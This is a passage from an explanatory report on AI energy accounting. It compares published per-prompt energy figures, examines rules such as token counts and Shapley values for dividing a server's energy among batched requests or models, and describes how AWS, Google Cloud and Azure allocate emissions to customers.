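Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft used published speed benchmarks to simulate queries on Nvidia H100 servers. They assumed that a server draws about 70% of its maximum power and included the building's overhead. They accounted for idle capacity only in their fleet total, through a factor of 1.31. Garland and Heneghan break that factor into 1.08 for uneven demand, 1.10 for networking and 1.10 for redundant machines. The factors for uneven demand and redundant machines correspond roughly to Google's idle machines and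 multiply to 1.19.

| Figure | Published (Wh) | What it counts | On Google's boundary (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Accelerators, host, idle machines, overhead | 0.24 |
| Microsoft researchers, models above 200 billion parameters | 0.31 | Server and overhead | 0.37 |
| Microsoft researchers, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 | Server and overhead | 0.46 |
| ML.ENERGY, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 | GPUs | 0.36 |
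| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | Not stated | Unknown |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the Microsoft estimate is 1.9 times the ML.ENERGY measurement as published and 1.3 times after conversion to the same boundary. The difference in boundaries therefore explains more than half of that gap. Conversion widens the gap between the Google and Microsoft figures, from a ratio of 1.3 to 1.5, because Microsoft's figure leaves out something that Google's includes.

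Google's prompts may use less energy because its chips are more efficient, its models are smaller or its answers are shorter. Outsiders can't tell which, since Google doesn't state how many tokens the median prompt involves. Llopis-Garcia compared Google's 0.24 Wh figure with estimates for a large model at two plausible lengths. The figure was 35% below the estimate for a 928-token prompt with a 282-token answer, and 11% above the estimate for a 100-token prompt with a 300-token answer. The unknown length shifts the comparison by a factor of 1.7, as much as widening the measurement from accelerators alone to Google's full boundary.

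Larger gaps between energy estimates usually come from how busy the machines are. Elsworth and colleagues point to two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B that differ sixfold. The higher one comes from AI Energy Score, a benchmark that runs one request at a time, whereas a commercial service runs many at once. Adjusting for cooling or idle machines would not close that gap.

Other estimates now use Google's breakdown. Llopis-Garcia multiplies accelerator energy by 1.98 to cover everything else, and the Sustainable AI Group, which estimates the energy of closed models, multiplies it by 2.39. The multipliers differ because Llopis-Garcia uses a PUE of 1.2 and the Sustainable AI Group uses 1.45, which its *CLEER Dashboard* gives as the US average. Both take their 10% allowance for idle machines from Google's paper. If Google's 0.02 Wh for idle machines is unusual for the industry, estimates for companies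 that have never disclosed anything will be off.

### Checking and updating the figure

Only Google holds the data behind the 0.24 Wh figure. To check it, an auditor would need the power-supply readings, the records of which machines were assigned to which job, and the number of prompts each model answered. All of these exist, because the method depends on them, but Google has not published any.

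One entry in the paper's table doesn't match its other figures. Under the existing approach, 0.10 Wh at 94 g per kWh should cause about 0.009 g of electricity emissions. The table gives 0.016 g, which is what 0.17 Wh, the energy for all four components at those sites, would cause. The error doesn't affect the main result. Outsiders can find it because Google published its formulas and factors, which OpenAI did not do.

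No large laboratory, including Google, appears to have published a newer per-prompt figure by early December 2026. In November, Garland and Heneghan still compared their model with the 2025 figures, and Mukherjee was still discussing Google's. Google's 2026 environmental report gave new totals for electricity, water and emissions, but the Axios summary of it includes no per-prompt figure.

An energy figure for a prompt is of little use without its month, because a 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. People have also begun to use AI differently since then. Fast Company Middle East reported that Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, suspected that the Google and OpenAI figures no longer reflected real use and spent eight weeks in the summer of 2026 logging 1,138 prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Skeptical Science's *The real energy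 use of agentic AI* puts such a prompt at around 150 Wh (range 60 to 290), roughly 600 times the median chat prompt.

That estimate comes from outside the company and is uncertain by a factor of several, but even its lower end is 250 times Google's figure. One instruction to an agent can set off hours of work, so the number of prompts no longer measures how much work a model did. Energy per token for a named model would be a better measure, though it would still need a rule for counting long inputs and idle machines. Llopis-Garcia found no major provider that publishes energy per token for a named model.

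## Dividing a server's energy among the requests it handles at once

Google didn't have to divide a server's power among simultaneous prompts because it reported an average over all the prompts that one model answered. But an operator needs a rule for splitting one power reading among simultaneous work when two models share a machine, or when a customer wants to know the energy used by its own requests to a model that other customers also use.

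### How requests share a machine

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in a single pass and keeps the intermediate results in memory. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, using those stored results at every step. Servers batch requests, meaning they run many through the model together. With continuous batching, a new request can join the batch while others are in progress, and a finished one can leave without waiting for the rest.

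Some requests in a batch may be in prefill while others are in decode. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study of power planning for data centres, reports that processing a new prompt drives a GPU to 80–90% of its rated power. A power reading at that moment includes the power used for both the new prompt and all the answers in progress.

Running requests as a batch uses much less energy than running them one at a time. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the JouleShare method, reports tests on groups of eight requests on one GPU. On average, a group used 8,532 joules (J) above the GPU's idle draw when the requests ran one at a time and 1,989 J when they ran as a batch. The operator therefore can't simply assign each request the energy it would have used alone, because the eight figures would add up to more than four times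 what the batch used.

Part of a batch's energy doesn't depend on how much text comes out. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, describe a batch's GPU energy as

E = E(fixed) + N × E(step)

where E(fixed) covers prefill and setup, N is the number of tokens each request generates, and E(step) is the energy of generating one more token for every request. They ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H200, with 16 requests in the batch and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Raising the output from 10 to 512 tokens per request cut the energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 J, while the batch's total rose from 1,190 to 5,930 J. These totals imply a fixed part of about 1,100 J and about 9.4 J for each step. The fixed part is then 92% of the energy for the short answers and 18% for the long ones.

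Batching also saves more energy for some requests than for others. With 10-token answers, a batch of 16 used 6.3 times less energy per token than a single request when prompts were 512 tokens long, but only 1.17 times less when prompts were about 4,000 tokens long.

Programs that share a server but not a batch slow each other down. *Fair-CO2* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2025) measured pairs of programs on a server without GPUs. A physics simulation took 87% longer when it ran beside a geometry program, which took only 39% longer. An operator that divides energy in proportion to running time would assign the simulation a larger share because its neighbour slowed it down.

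### Four ways to divide the reading

The simplest rule divides the energy by tokens:

E(i) = E × (p(i) + d(i)) / Σ (p + d)

Here p(i) is the number of prompt tokens in request i, d(i) is the number of generated tokens, and the sum runs over all requests in the batch.

A rule based on time in each phase comes from Lu (2026), in *GreenPassport*, a proposed record of the carbon behind an AI request that a data centre in another country may handle. The operator first subtracts the baseline and then divides what remains:

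E(i) = (E − E(idle)) × w(i) / Σ w

w(i) = T(prefill) + μ × T(decode) + ν × M

T is the time that the request's tokens kept the chips active in each phase, M is the memory its stored results occupied, and μ and ν are weights that the operator declares. The request is also assigned any energy used only to serve it.

Marginal energy is the amount by which the total would fall without one user:

E(i) = E(everyone) − E(everyone except i)

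The Shapley value, the rule from game theory that JouleShare uses as its reference, takes the energy that a user adds on arrival and averages it over every order in which the users could have arrived:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ E(S with i) − E(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, where |S| is the size of the group and n is the total number of users. The fraction is the proportion of possible arrival orders in which exactly the users in S come before i. Economists like this rule because the shares always add up to the total, identical users get identical shares, and a user that adds nothing gets a share of zero.

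### Two models on one server

Suppose that two models, again called A and B, now share one server. The server draws 300 W when neither is working, 600 W when only A is, 500 W when only B is, and 800 W when both are.

Without model A, the server's power would fall from 800 to 500 W, so A's marginal power is 300 W. Model B's is 200 W. The remaining 300 W stays unassigned, because the server would still be on if either model were removed.

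The Shapley value averages the power each request adds over the two possible orders of arrival. If A arrives first, the server goes from off to 600 W, and if A arrives second, it goes from 500 to 800 W, so A's share is 450 W. B adds 500 W or 200 W, so its share is 350 W, and the two shares add up to 800 W. In effect, the rule splits the baseline equally, as CNCF prefers for customers of an ordinary server. Dividing the baseline in proportion to dynamic power instead gives A 480 W and B 320 W.

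To compare the other rules, suppose that A handles three-quarters of the tokens and that both models have the same weighted time on the chips.

| Rule | Model A (W) | Model B (W) | Unassigned (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Phase time after subtracting the baseline | 250 | 250 | 300 |
| Shapley value, whole server | 450 | 350 | 0 |
| Baseline shared by dynamic power | 480 | 320 | 0 |
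| Tokens | 600 | 200 | 0 |

Much of the spread comes from how each method treats the baseline. An operator that subtracted the 300 W first and applied the Shapley value to the rest, as JouleShare does, would get 300 and 200 W, the same as the marginal figures. The two rules differ when the models affect each other's power. If A and B together drew only 700 W, the marginal rule would assign them 200 and 100 W. That would leave 400 W unassigned, which is the 300 W baseline plus 100 W from crediting the full saving to both models. The Shapley value, applied to the full 700 W, would assign 400 and 300 W.

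The Shapley value depends on who counts as a user, which is a weakness for reporting. If A's developer registered two variants that each added 150 W, the baseline would be split three ways. The variants would get 500 W between them and B only 300 W, although the server did the same work. A rule for model reports would have to define when a variant counts as a separate model.

### How far token counts stray

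Luo and colleagues measured the Shapley value directly. For each group of eight requests, they ran all 255 non-empty subsets on a GPU and recorded the energy each run used above idle. They did this for 80 groups, each with both fixed and continuous batching, for a total of 40,800 runs. The groups covered four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tasks ranging from chat to long documents and step-by-step mathematics.

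The error measure is the sum of the absolute differences between each request's share and its Shapley value, divided by the batch's energy. It counts each misattributed joule twice, once for the request that got too little and once for the request that got too much, so an error of 0.44 means 22% of the energy was attributed to the wrong requests.

| Rule | Fixed batches | Continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
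| Tokens | 0.440 | 0.458 |
| Energy of each request when run alone, scaled down to the total | 0.163 | 0.207 |
| Separate weights for prompt and output tokens, fitted to batch totals | 0.367 | 0.335 |
| JCalib | 0.116 | 0.177 |

JCalib, the practical part of JouleShare, is a small statistical model that predicts Shapley shares from token counts after training on the measured groups. A prediction takes about 0.003 milliseconds per request and needs no GPU. Collecting the training data takes 1,275 runs for each combination of model and type of work, although a calibration from some models carried over well to others (an error of 0.127 with fixed batches).

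The token rule's error comes mostly from mixing unlike requests. For chat alone, the error was between 0.09 and 0.16 with fixed batches, which is good enough for many purposes. In the worst group, the token rule assigned 2,528 J to a request with an 8,254-token prompt, while the Shapley value assigned it 975 J, a difference of 43% of the batch's energy. The token rule assigned too little energy to requests with short prompts and long answers, because a GPU processes prompt tokens together and so uses far less energy on each of them than on a generated token.

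The results are less certain for large batches. With 16 requests, exact measurement would take 65,535 runs per group, so the researchers sampled the arrival orders, which still took 83,456 runs for eight groups across both kinds of batching. Under continuous batching, the token rule's error stayed at about 0.51, but JCalib's rose from 0.196 to 0.283 on the same type of GPU. The researchers have not tested the method on live traffic or on models above 14 billion parameters, and the models that regulators care most about are much larger than that.

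### Declared weights

GreenPassport's rule takes little computation, since it needs only a weighted sum for each request, but the operator has to log how long each request spent in each phase and how much memory it held. The weights are uncertain, and they can change the result substantially. For example, suppose one request has 3 units of prefill time and 1 of decode, while another has 1 and 9. Ignoring memory, the first request gets 29% of the energy if μ, the weight on decode time, is 1, and 53% if μ is 0.2.

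In JouleShare, Luo and colleagues fitted two weights to batch totals and did little better than plain token counting. Fitting weights for the same two inputs to measured Shapley shares cut the error to 0.129 with fixed batches. Lu's rule weights time instead of tokens, so this result may not carry over to it, but an operator that picks its weights without measuring them has little basis for trusting the split.

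Lu did not compare the sharing rule with a reference. The paper's headline median error of 23.0% is for a separate formula that predicts a response's GPU energy from public facts about the model and hardware. Lu tested that formula on H100 and B200 measurements, where the next best method had a median error of 52.6%.

The record's compulsory field for the sharing rule may be the more useful idea for governance. An operator that replaces the default rule with a simple proxy, such as output tokens, gets a lower grade for its report, and a verifier checks whether the rule has changed. The EU form has no field for the sharing rule, only a general method box.

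### Charging for the peak

Fair-CO2 divides a whole data centre's emissions among workloads (programs or virtual machines) and leaves individual requests to future work. Its benchmark for a fair division is again the Shapley value. Calculating that exactly means considering every combination of workloads, and the number of combinations doubles with each workload added. A large cloud runs millions of workloads in a month, so Han and colleagues apply the Shapley value to periods of time rather than to workloads.

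Suppose a fleet needs 100 servers by day and 40 at night. If day is counted first, it requires 100 servers and night adds none. If night is counted first, it requires 40 and day adds 60. Averaged over the two orders, day accounts for 80 servers and night for 20, so each server-hour used by day is assigned four times as much of the baseline energy and the emissions from making the hardware as one used at night. Similar reasoning supports attributing the hall's spare machines to the model whose busy hours required them.

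In a second step, Fair-CO2 uses records of past pairings to estimate how much each program is slowed by sharing a server and how much it slows others, then adjusts both programs' shares.

Han and colleagues simulated 10,000 schedules of up to 22 workloads to test the first step and 10,000 sets of up to 100 paired workloads to test the second. The comparison method divides fixed costs according to capacity reserved over time and dynamic energy according to processor use, as Google's internal accounting and the Green Software Foundation's formula do.

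| Test and method | Average deviation from the Shapley value | Worst share in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing demand, usual method | about 80% | 279% |
| Changing demand, rate proportional to demand | about 31% | 90% |
| Changing demand, Fair-CO2 | about 19% | about 55% |
| Shared servers, usual method | 9.7% | about 32% |
| Shared servers, Fair-CO2 | 1.7% | about 5% |

Calculating the rates for a 30-day record at five-minute intervals took 27 seconds on one core of a desktop computer, so any cloud company has enough computing power to do it.

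The evidence comes from ordinary processors. The test programs included a language model, but it ran without a GPU and answered one request at a time, so the results don't show how well the neighbour correction would work for models that share GPUs. The method also has a known bias that seems important for AI. It can assign too much of the fixed overhead to workloads that run all the time, such as a chatbot that runs day and night for a year, because some of that overhead is assigned to quiet periods, when only long-running workloads are active.

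### Adding up, holding steady and repeating the calculation

An auditor would want a rule whose energy shares add up to the meter reading, change little when load changes slightly, and can be recalculated from records. None of the rules in this section does all three well.

The energy that JouleShare and GreenPassport assign to requests does not add up to the server's metered total, because both subtract idle power and JouleShare measures only the GPU. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by the JouleShare group, reports that GPU readings missed 41–45% of the energy measured for a whole server with two Nvidia GPUs. JCalib's shares add up exactly to the GPU energy above idle, which may be less than half of the energy the operator pays for.

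The same paper shows how load affects the figures. The researchers ran a 27-billion-parameter model on the server and raised the rate at which requests arrived. The last column is the increase in power from the previous row divided by the increase in tokens per second.

| Requests per second | Server power (W) | Output (tokens per second) | Average energy (J per token) | Energy of each extra token (J) |
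|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 | – |
| 2 | 1,265 | 595 | 2.13 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1,354 | 1,449 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The average falls smoothly, but the marginal figure drops by more than three-quarters and then jumps fivefold. Some of the jump may be measurement noise, since the last step adds only 21 W, but a rule this sensitive to noise would be a poor basis for a report. Lu also warns that marginal energy can be unstable when load is low. At eight requests per second, assigning every token 0.09 J would account for only a tenth of the server's power.

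If a rule's shares add up to the server's total energy, the energy it assigns per token will vary from hour to hour with the server's load. A customer whose own requests never changed would see its energy per token fall by two-thirds as other customers filled the server. The operator can reduce this variation by setting one rate for the month, dividing the month's energy by the month's tokens. The shares then add up over the month, and customers who use the server at quiet times are not assigned more energy per token.

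Token counts are a better measure of energy use than the JouleShare results alone suggest, provided the load stays the same. Luo and colleagues also had their server solve mathematics problems one at a time, with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning produced up to 75% more tokens per problem, and the energy per token differed by less than 1%. But with only one problem running at a time, each token took almost 30 J, 32 times as much as on the full server.

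The Shapley value has a different kind of jump, which occurs when a model leaves the server. If B's work shrank until it added only 1 W, B would still be assigned 151 W, which is half the baseline plus the 1 W it adds. Sharing the baseline by dynamic power would assign it 2 W. If B then left the server, A's share would rise from 450 to 600 W. Assigning half the baseline to B is defensible if B occupies memory and has to respond immediately, but not if the operator could easily have moved it.

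| Rule | Adds up to the server's meter | What an auditor needs to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Yes, if it divides the whole reading | Token counts, which companies already keep for billing |
| Phase time (GreenPassport) | No, the baseline is left over | Timings and memory use for each request, and the weights |
| Marginal | No | A rerun without each user |
| Shapley value | Yes, if it includes the baseline | A rerun of every combination of users |
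| JCalib | No, it covers only GPU energy above idle | Token counts, GPU readings and the calibration |
| Fair-CO2 | Yes | Demand across the fleet and a history of which programs shared servers |

Shapley measurements are repeatable in a laboratory. When JouleShare measured eight groups three times each, the energy of a subset varied by about 1%. But the length of a model's answer often changed with the other requests in the batch, and an auditor replaying real traffic would need the users' prompts. Fair-CO2 raises a milder privacy problem, since its records of how programs affect each other could reveal something about what customers run.

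For a legal report, the best of these methods for customers of one model seems to be the token rule, using the whole server's energy and a monthly rate. It is crude, but an auditor could check it with two numbers from the operator and one from the customer's bill. JCalib would be fairer to customers with long prompts if an independent party did the calibration.

### Errors in a yearly total for one model

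A regulator who wants a model's total energy use for the year can ignore most errors in the split among requests. If a server runs only one model, the shares add up to the same total under every rule that divides the whole meter reading. The requests in a batch normally run through the same model, so the 22% that the token rule misplaces goes to the wrong customers but still counts toward the right model.

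Fine-tuned variants can be an exception, because some run as small add-ons to a shared base model and can join the same batch. If a variant for summarising documents always shared batches with a chat variant, the token rule would probably assign too much energy to the summarising variant every day. A year of data wouldn't reduce that error, because it would always be an overestimate.

When models run side by side on a server, some errors in dividing energy by running time average out as programs move around and get different neighbours, but others may persist. Han and colleagues found that one or two past pairings were often enough to estimate how a program behaves beside others, which suggests that a program's tendency to slow its neighbours is lasting. A rule based on running time would make a model that regularly slows others look too efficient all year.

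Random meter noise cancels out in a yearly sum, but a constant offset does not. In the master's thesis *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems*, Steinke (2024) compared a socket meter with Kepler, software that estimates the power each program uses. Kepler's estimates for the whole machine were off by a constant of about 5 W on average. Correcting the per-program estimates with the meter improved them by about 50% for GPU work and 3.5% for CPU work.

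The size of these lasting errors differs greatly. Suppose the two-GPU server in the load test ran at its highest load all year, using about 12,000 kWh:

| Error | Effect over the year (kWh) |
|---|---|
| A constant offset of 5 W | 44 |
| GPU sensors that always read 5% high | 350 |
| Counting only the GPUs | −5,000 |

Steinke cites 5% as the limit on sensor error for recent Nvidia chips. Leaving out the rest of the server causes an error about 14 times as large, which a whole-server meter would fix.

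The baseline is the other large item, at 300 of the 800 W on the server that A and B share. A rule that subtracts it would omit about 2,600 kWh a year. If the operator includes it, splitting it equally rather than by dynamic power changes A's figure by only 30 W, or about 260 kWh a year.

The sharing rule's effect on a model's yearly total depends on how much of the model's energy is used on servers that also run other models. If those servers accounted for 5% of the energy and the rule were wrong by 40%, the total would be wrong by 2%. If a provider reported this share alongside the total, officials could see whether the sharing rule deserved attention.

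## Carbon reports from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

A developer that rents its machines can't read their electricity meters, so it depends on what the cloud company reports. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each give customers a monthly estimate of the emissions from their cloud use. The estimates follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, for example by burning diesel in backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain, including the manufacture of its servers.

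All three tools now cover all three emissions scopes, but as of October 2026 none of them reports AI use by model, according to Llopis-Garcia. They divide emissions by account, product and region, so a developer can get a figure for one model only if that model matches one of those units.

### AWS: planned power, then machine-hours

AWS starts with the emissions of a whole region, such as Frankfurt or Ohio, and allocates them to customer accounts in three steps, according to Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025).

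AWS first divides the region's emissions among its server racks in proportion to their planned power draw, which is the average power AWS expects a rack to use at busy times. In Amazon's example, a region has 500 tonnes of emissions and racks with a total planned draw of 1,000 kVA (roughly 1,000 kW). Five racks with a combined draw of 800 kVA get 400 tonnes, and 80 racks of another type with a combined draw of 150 kVA get 75 tonnes. AWS then adds the emissions from making each rack.

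Next, AWS divides each rack type's emissions among the cloud services that use it. For EC2, which rents out servers, it measures use in machine-hours, adjusted for the machine's size. Finally, AWS divides each service's emissions among customer accounts by the same measure. For services without racks of their own, it splits emissions by what each customer would have paid without discounts.

No step uses the measured power of an individual server. In the hall example, the computing equipment used 1,000 MWh in a month, an average of about 1.4 MW. Suppose AWS had planned for the hall to draw 2 MW, and racks across the region drew half their planned power on average. AWS would then assign the hall 720 MWh of computing energy, 28% too little. A customer can't check for this error without knowing the planned and actual draw of every rack in the region.

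AWS assigns all of a rack's emissions, including those from unused capacity, to the services and customers that use that rack type. If a quarter of a region's GPU racks stood empty, each machine-hour on the others would be assigned a third more emissions. When racks or regions less than a year old are less busy than older racks of the same type, AWS instead spreads the excess emissions over that type's users worldwide. The newest AI chips may not yet have any racks that are a year old, and Amazon doesn't explain what it would compare them with in that case.

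Customers get both location-based and market-based figures. AWS spreads the emissions from making racks over six years and those from constructing buildings over 50, and leaves out emissions from disposal. A rack that stays in use after six years carries no manufacturing emissions, so a model trained on old chips gets a lower figure. The tool also omits AWS hardware on customers' own sites, according to AWS's *System boundary*.

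Customers can break down their AWS emissions data by region, service and account. TechInformed reports that only EC2, storage and content delivery appear separately, with everything else under "Other". A developer that rents plain servers would therefore see an EC2 line, while one that trains through SageMaker, Amazon's managed machine-learning service, would see its emissions mixed with those of unrelated services. In April 2026 the console had no metrics specific to Amazon's AI services, according to Trellis' *Amazon opens up its cloud emissions data* (2026).

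AWS publishes each month's figures between the 15th and 21st of the following month. To do this, it estimates electricity use, then replaces the estimates with data from utility invoices by June of the next year. Corrections can be large. AWS's *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool Release Notes* (2026) report that the tool overestimated location-based emissions by about 29% in Frankfurt and 6% in Paris between January 2024 and March 2025. A developer that used those figures to document a model's energy use would have had to revise the documentation.

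AWS has the strongest outside check of the three companies. The consultancy Apex gave version 3.0 of AWS's method "limited" assurance, meaning that it found no sign of a material error. Apex's *Independent Validation Opinion Declaration*, dated October 2025, excludes Amazon's own emissions totals, which the method divides among customers.

Six months later, AWS corrected three problems in the data behind that version. In one, the model had left out a day each month when spreading each rack's manufacturing emissions over time. The cause may be the published formula, which subtracts the month's first date from its last and so gives 29 days for a 30-day month. The error is about 3% of the racks' manufacturing emissions, and Apex had used a 5% threshold for errors in the data it sampled.

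### Google Cloud: metered machines, then list prices

According to Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*, Google records each machine's power use every hour, along with which internal services were using the machine. Internal services are the company's own software that Google's cloud products run on.

Google splits a machine's dynamic energy among the services that used it that hour in proportion to their processor use. It divides baseline energy according to the processors, memory and storage that each service has reserved, even if the service didn't use them. Google then adds cooling and other overhead in proportion to each machine's energy. It also assigns the energy of shared software to the services that call it, based on their use or, where usage data are limited, on internal costs.

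Google's method treats idle capacity better than the AWS method does, because reserving machines increases the energy assigned to a service. It seems less suited to AI servers, where GPUs or similar chips do most of the computing. Google doesn't list these chips among the resources it uses to divide baseline energy, and it divides dynamic energy by CPU use, which is a poor guide to how hard the chips worked. CPU use doesn't matter when one service has the whole machine, because that service is assigned all the machine's dynamic energy.

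In the last steps, however, Google allocates emissions by price instead of by measurement. It sells its products in units called SKUs, such as an hour of a certain machine in a certain region. Within one service and location, it sets each SKU's emissions in proportion to its list price. Suppose one service rents out two kinds of chip in the same location at $2 and $6 an hour. Google would assign three times the emissions to an hour on the second chip, even if it draws only twice the power. If Google cut the higher price to $4, the ratio would fall to two without any change in the machines.

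Google multiplies each customer's purchases by these rates. Two customers that buy the same SKU in the same region and month therefore get the same emissions per unit, regardless of how heavily they use the chips. Customers' shares must also add up to all of Google Cloud's electricity emissions, so they include emissions from powering unsold machines.

Before 2026, Google left some of the emissions from running AI models unallocated, according to Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint* release notes (2026). Starting with the January 2026 data, it assigns them to the services involved, mainly Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models. The change follows the method behind the Gemini prompt figure. But Google spreads the increase over every SKU in a service, so a customer that only trains its own model on Vertex AI is probably assigned some of the emissions from other customers' chats.

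Google gives location-based figures, calculated with hourly grid data where available, and market-based figures, calculated with annual data. It spreads the emissions from making equipment over four years and those from buildings over 20. A server with the same manufacturing emissions would therefore be assigned 1.5 times as much per year of service at Google as at AWS. Google allocates these emissions worldwide in proportion to electricity use, so they don't reflect which machines a customer rented.

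Google Cloud breaks its carbon data down by service, project, region and month, and the data arrive about half a month late. Only customers in a private preview can see energy figures. Outside consultants reviewed the method and found it reasonable, but nobody has provided assurance for the customer data.

### Azure: a rate for each region

According to its calculation method, Microsoft sets a rate for each data centre region, in emissions per unit of Azure usage, and applies it to each customer's usage there. If the rate includes all the region's emissions, customers share the emissions from unsold capacity in proportion to their usage. The method spreads emissions from hardware manufacturing over six years and leaves out the buildings.

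Azure has two carbon reporting tools. The older one, the Emissions Impact Dashboard, shows emissions by subscription, Azure's unit for billing and managing services. Microsoft will retire it on 31 March 2027. Its replacement, Azure Carbon Optimization, shows emissions for individual resources, such as one virtual machine. It calculates emissions from billing and usage, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure carbon optimization (Preview)*.

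Microsoft's breakdown is the finest of the three, but that doesn't mean that Microsoft measures each resource. If two identical virtual machines run for the same number of hours in one region, a usage rate assigns them the same emissions, even if one trains a model while the other is idle.

Microsoft describes the method behind its emissions tools as "third party–validated". It is also improving its manufacturing data. *How Microsoft is advancing embodied carbon measurement at scale for Azure hardware* (Frost, Sousa and Aspauza, 2026) describes a method that combines life cycle assessment with product data and AI tools to calculate emissions from making data centre hardware. Better manufacturing data would change the total emissions to be allocated, but not the allocation rule.

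| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of a customer's share | Planned power of racks, then usage | Metered power of machines, then purchases and list prices | Usage, at a regional rate |
| Unused capacity | Users of the same rack type | The services that reserved it, then their customers | Probably all users in the region |
| Electricity emissions | Location-based and market-based | Location-based and market-based | Unclear |
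| Hardware manufacturing | Over 6 years | Over 4 years | Over 6 years |
| Buildings | Over 50 years | Over 20 years | Left out |
| Finest breakdown | Account, region and service | Project, region and service | Single resource |
| Delay after the month ends | 15 to 21 days | About 15 days | Unclear |
| Outside check | Limited assurance of the method | Review of the method | Validated, according to Microsoft |

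### The Sovereign Cloud Stack rule

The Sovereign Cloud Stack (SCS), a set of open standards for cloud platforms, extends Google's internal split to customers. As in the hall example, it assigns each customer baseline energy according to the capacity it reserved and dynamic energy according to what its virtual machines drew, without using prices. SCS recommends estimating dynamic energy with Kepler, the open-source tool that Steinke tested.

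This makes the result more useful for attributing energy to individual models. If a developer trains each model on its own virtual machines, the dynamic part is an estimate of the power that model drew. SCS also requires operators to keep inputs such as the grid factor and hardware lifespans separate from the code, so that an auditor can change one and see the effect. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure do not offer customers this option.

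The design divides baseline energy among customers according to their virtual processors, memory and storage. Its formula doesn't include GPUs, so a customer who reserved few processors and eight GPUs that sat idle would be assigned too little energy. So far, the design exists as a proof of concept called Leaf, and an operator would have to add GPUs to the formula before using it for model reports.

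### One rented cluster, two models

Suppose a developer rents all the machines in the hall for a month and trains both models on them. As before, model A occupies 50% of the machine-hours and B 30%, the rest are idle, and the hall uses 1,200 MWh, including the building's overhead. Of this, A's hours account for 720 MWh, B's for 408 and the idle hours for 72.

Suppose also that each cloud company assigns the right total to the hall, although AWS's use of planned power or Google's use of list prices could easily make that total wrong. If the developer leaves the servers on all month, all three tools in effect assign the same energy to every machine-hour. An SCS platform that also counted GPUs would come close to the metered figures.

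| Method | Model A (MWh) | Model B (MWh) | Idle hours (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered energy | 720 | 408 | 72 |
| Equal energy for each machine-hour | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| Metered, with idle hours shared by occupied hours | 765 | 435 | 0 |
| Equal, with idle hours shared by occupied hours | 750 | 450 | 0 |

The cloud tools assign the idle hours more than three times their metered energy. But once the developer divides these hours between the models, its figures are within 4% of the metered ones, because both models worked the chips about equally hard. The method fails when one model works the chips much harder than the other. If B were a reinforcement learning run that spent most of its time waiting and caused only 50 MWh of dynamic energy, metering would assign it 195 MWh and the cloud tools would assign it 360 MWh.

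Depending on the cloud company, the idle fifth may also disappear from the report if the developer switches the servers off but keeps the reservation. According to AWS's *Carbon emissions*, estimates follow usage and don't rise with one-time charges such as upfront commitments, so AWS would seem to spread the energy of the reserved machines across everyone who uses that rack type. Google counts the units a customer buys, so it probably still assigns paid reservations to the developer. Microsoft uses both billing and usage, which could lead to either result.

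The developer could use its own job records to state how many GPU-hours each model took. It could also state emissions for each model if it had given each one its own AWS account, Google project or Azure resource from the start. If both models ran in one account, it would have a single figure to divide between them, which would be 420 tonnes of location-based electricity emissions on a grid that emits 350 g of CO₂ per kWh.

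The developer would have to estimate the energy, except in Google's private preview. AWS's *Calculate your energy usage* tells customers to divide location-based electricity emissions by the grid's emission factor. Dividing Model A's 210 tonnes by 350 g per kWh gives back 600 MWh, but an outdated factor of 400 g would give 525 MWh.

AWS offers the result for information only and does not support the calculation in its central Canada and Cape Town regions. The calculation doesn't work with market-based emissions, because clean power contracts can bring them to zero. An annual grid factor would also give a misleading result with Google's figures if the developer trained mostly at night, because Google calculates location-based emissions hour by hour.

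The developer would also have to decide how to allocate the idle fifth and which model each failed run belongs to. It could improve the split by logging the GPUs' own power, as the Allen Institute did for OLMo, and dividing the cloud company's total in proportion to the logs. A developer with these options has little excuse for entering "N/A" on the EU form. It would need similar estimates for a provider score under the Green Software Foundation's SCI for AI. For an auditor, the machine-hours behind the bill may be better evidence than the carbon figure because they depend on fewer of the cloud company's assumptions.

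### What company reports add

Laws on company emissions could require companies to publish figures that cloud providers' tools show only to customers. California now requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in total annual revenue to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The rule covers about 2,500 companies, and the first deadline fell in the second week of November 2026. Until then, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026).

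Hours before the deadline, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement to file these reports. But it ruled that requiring a second set, on supply-chain emissions and due in 2027, was illegal. The California Chamber of Commerce called the ruling a victory for business. The state could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

The ruling matters a lot for developers that rent their machines. In the example, the cloud company buys the hall's electricity, so the emissions belong in its report and count as supply-chain emissions for the developer. Under the reports the court upheld, the developer could truthfully leave out all 1,200 MWh behind its two models, while the cloud company would include them in a total for everything it does. A developer that ran its own data centre would have to report the same training.

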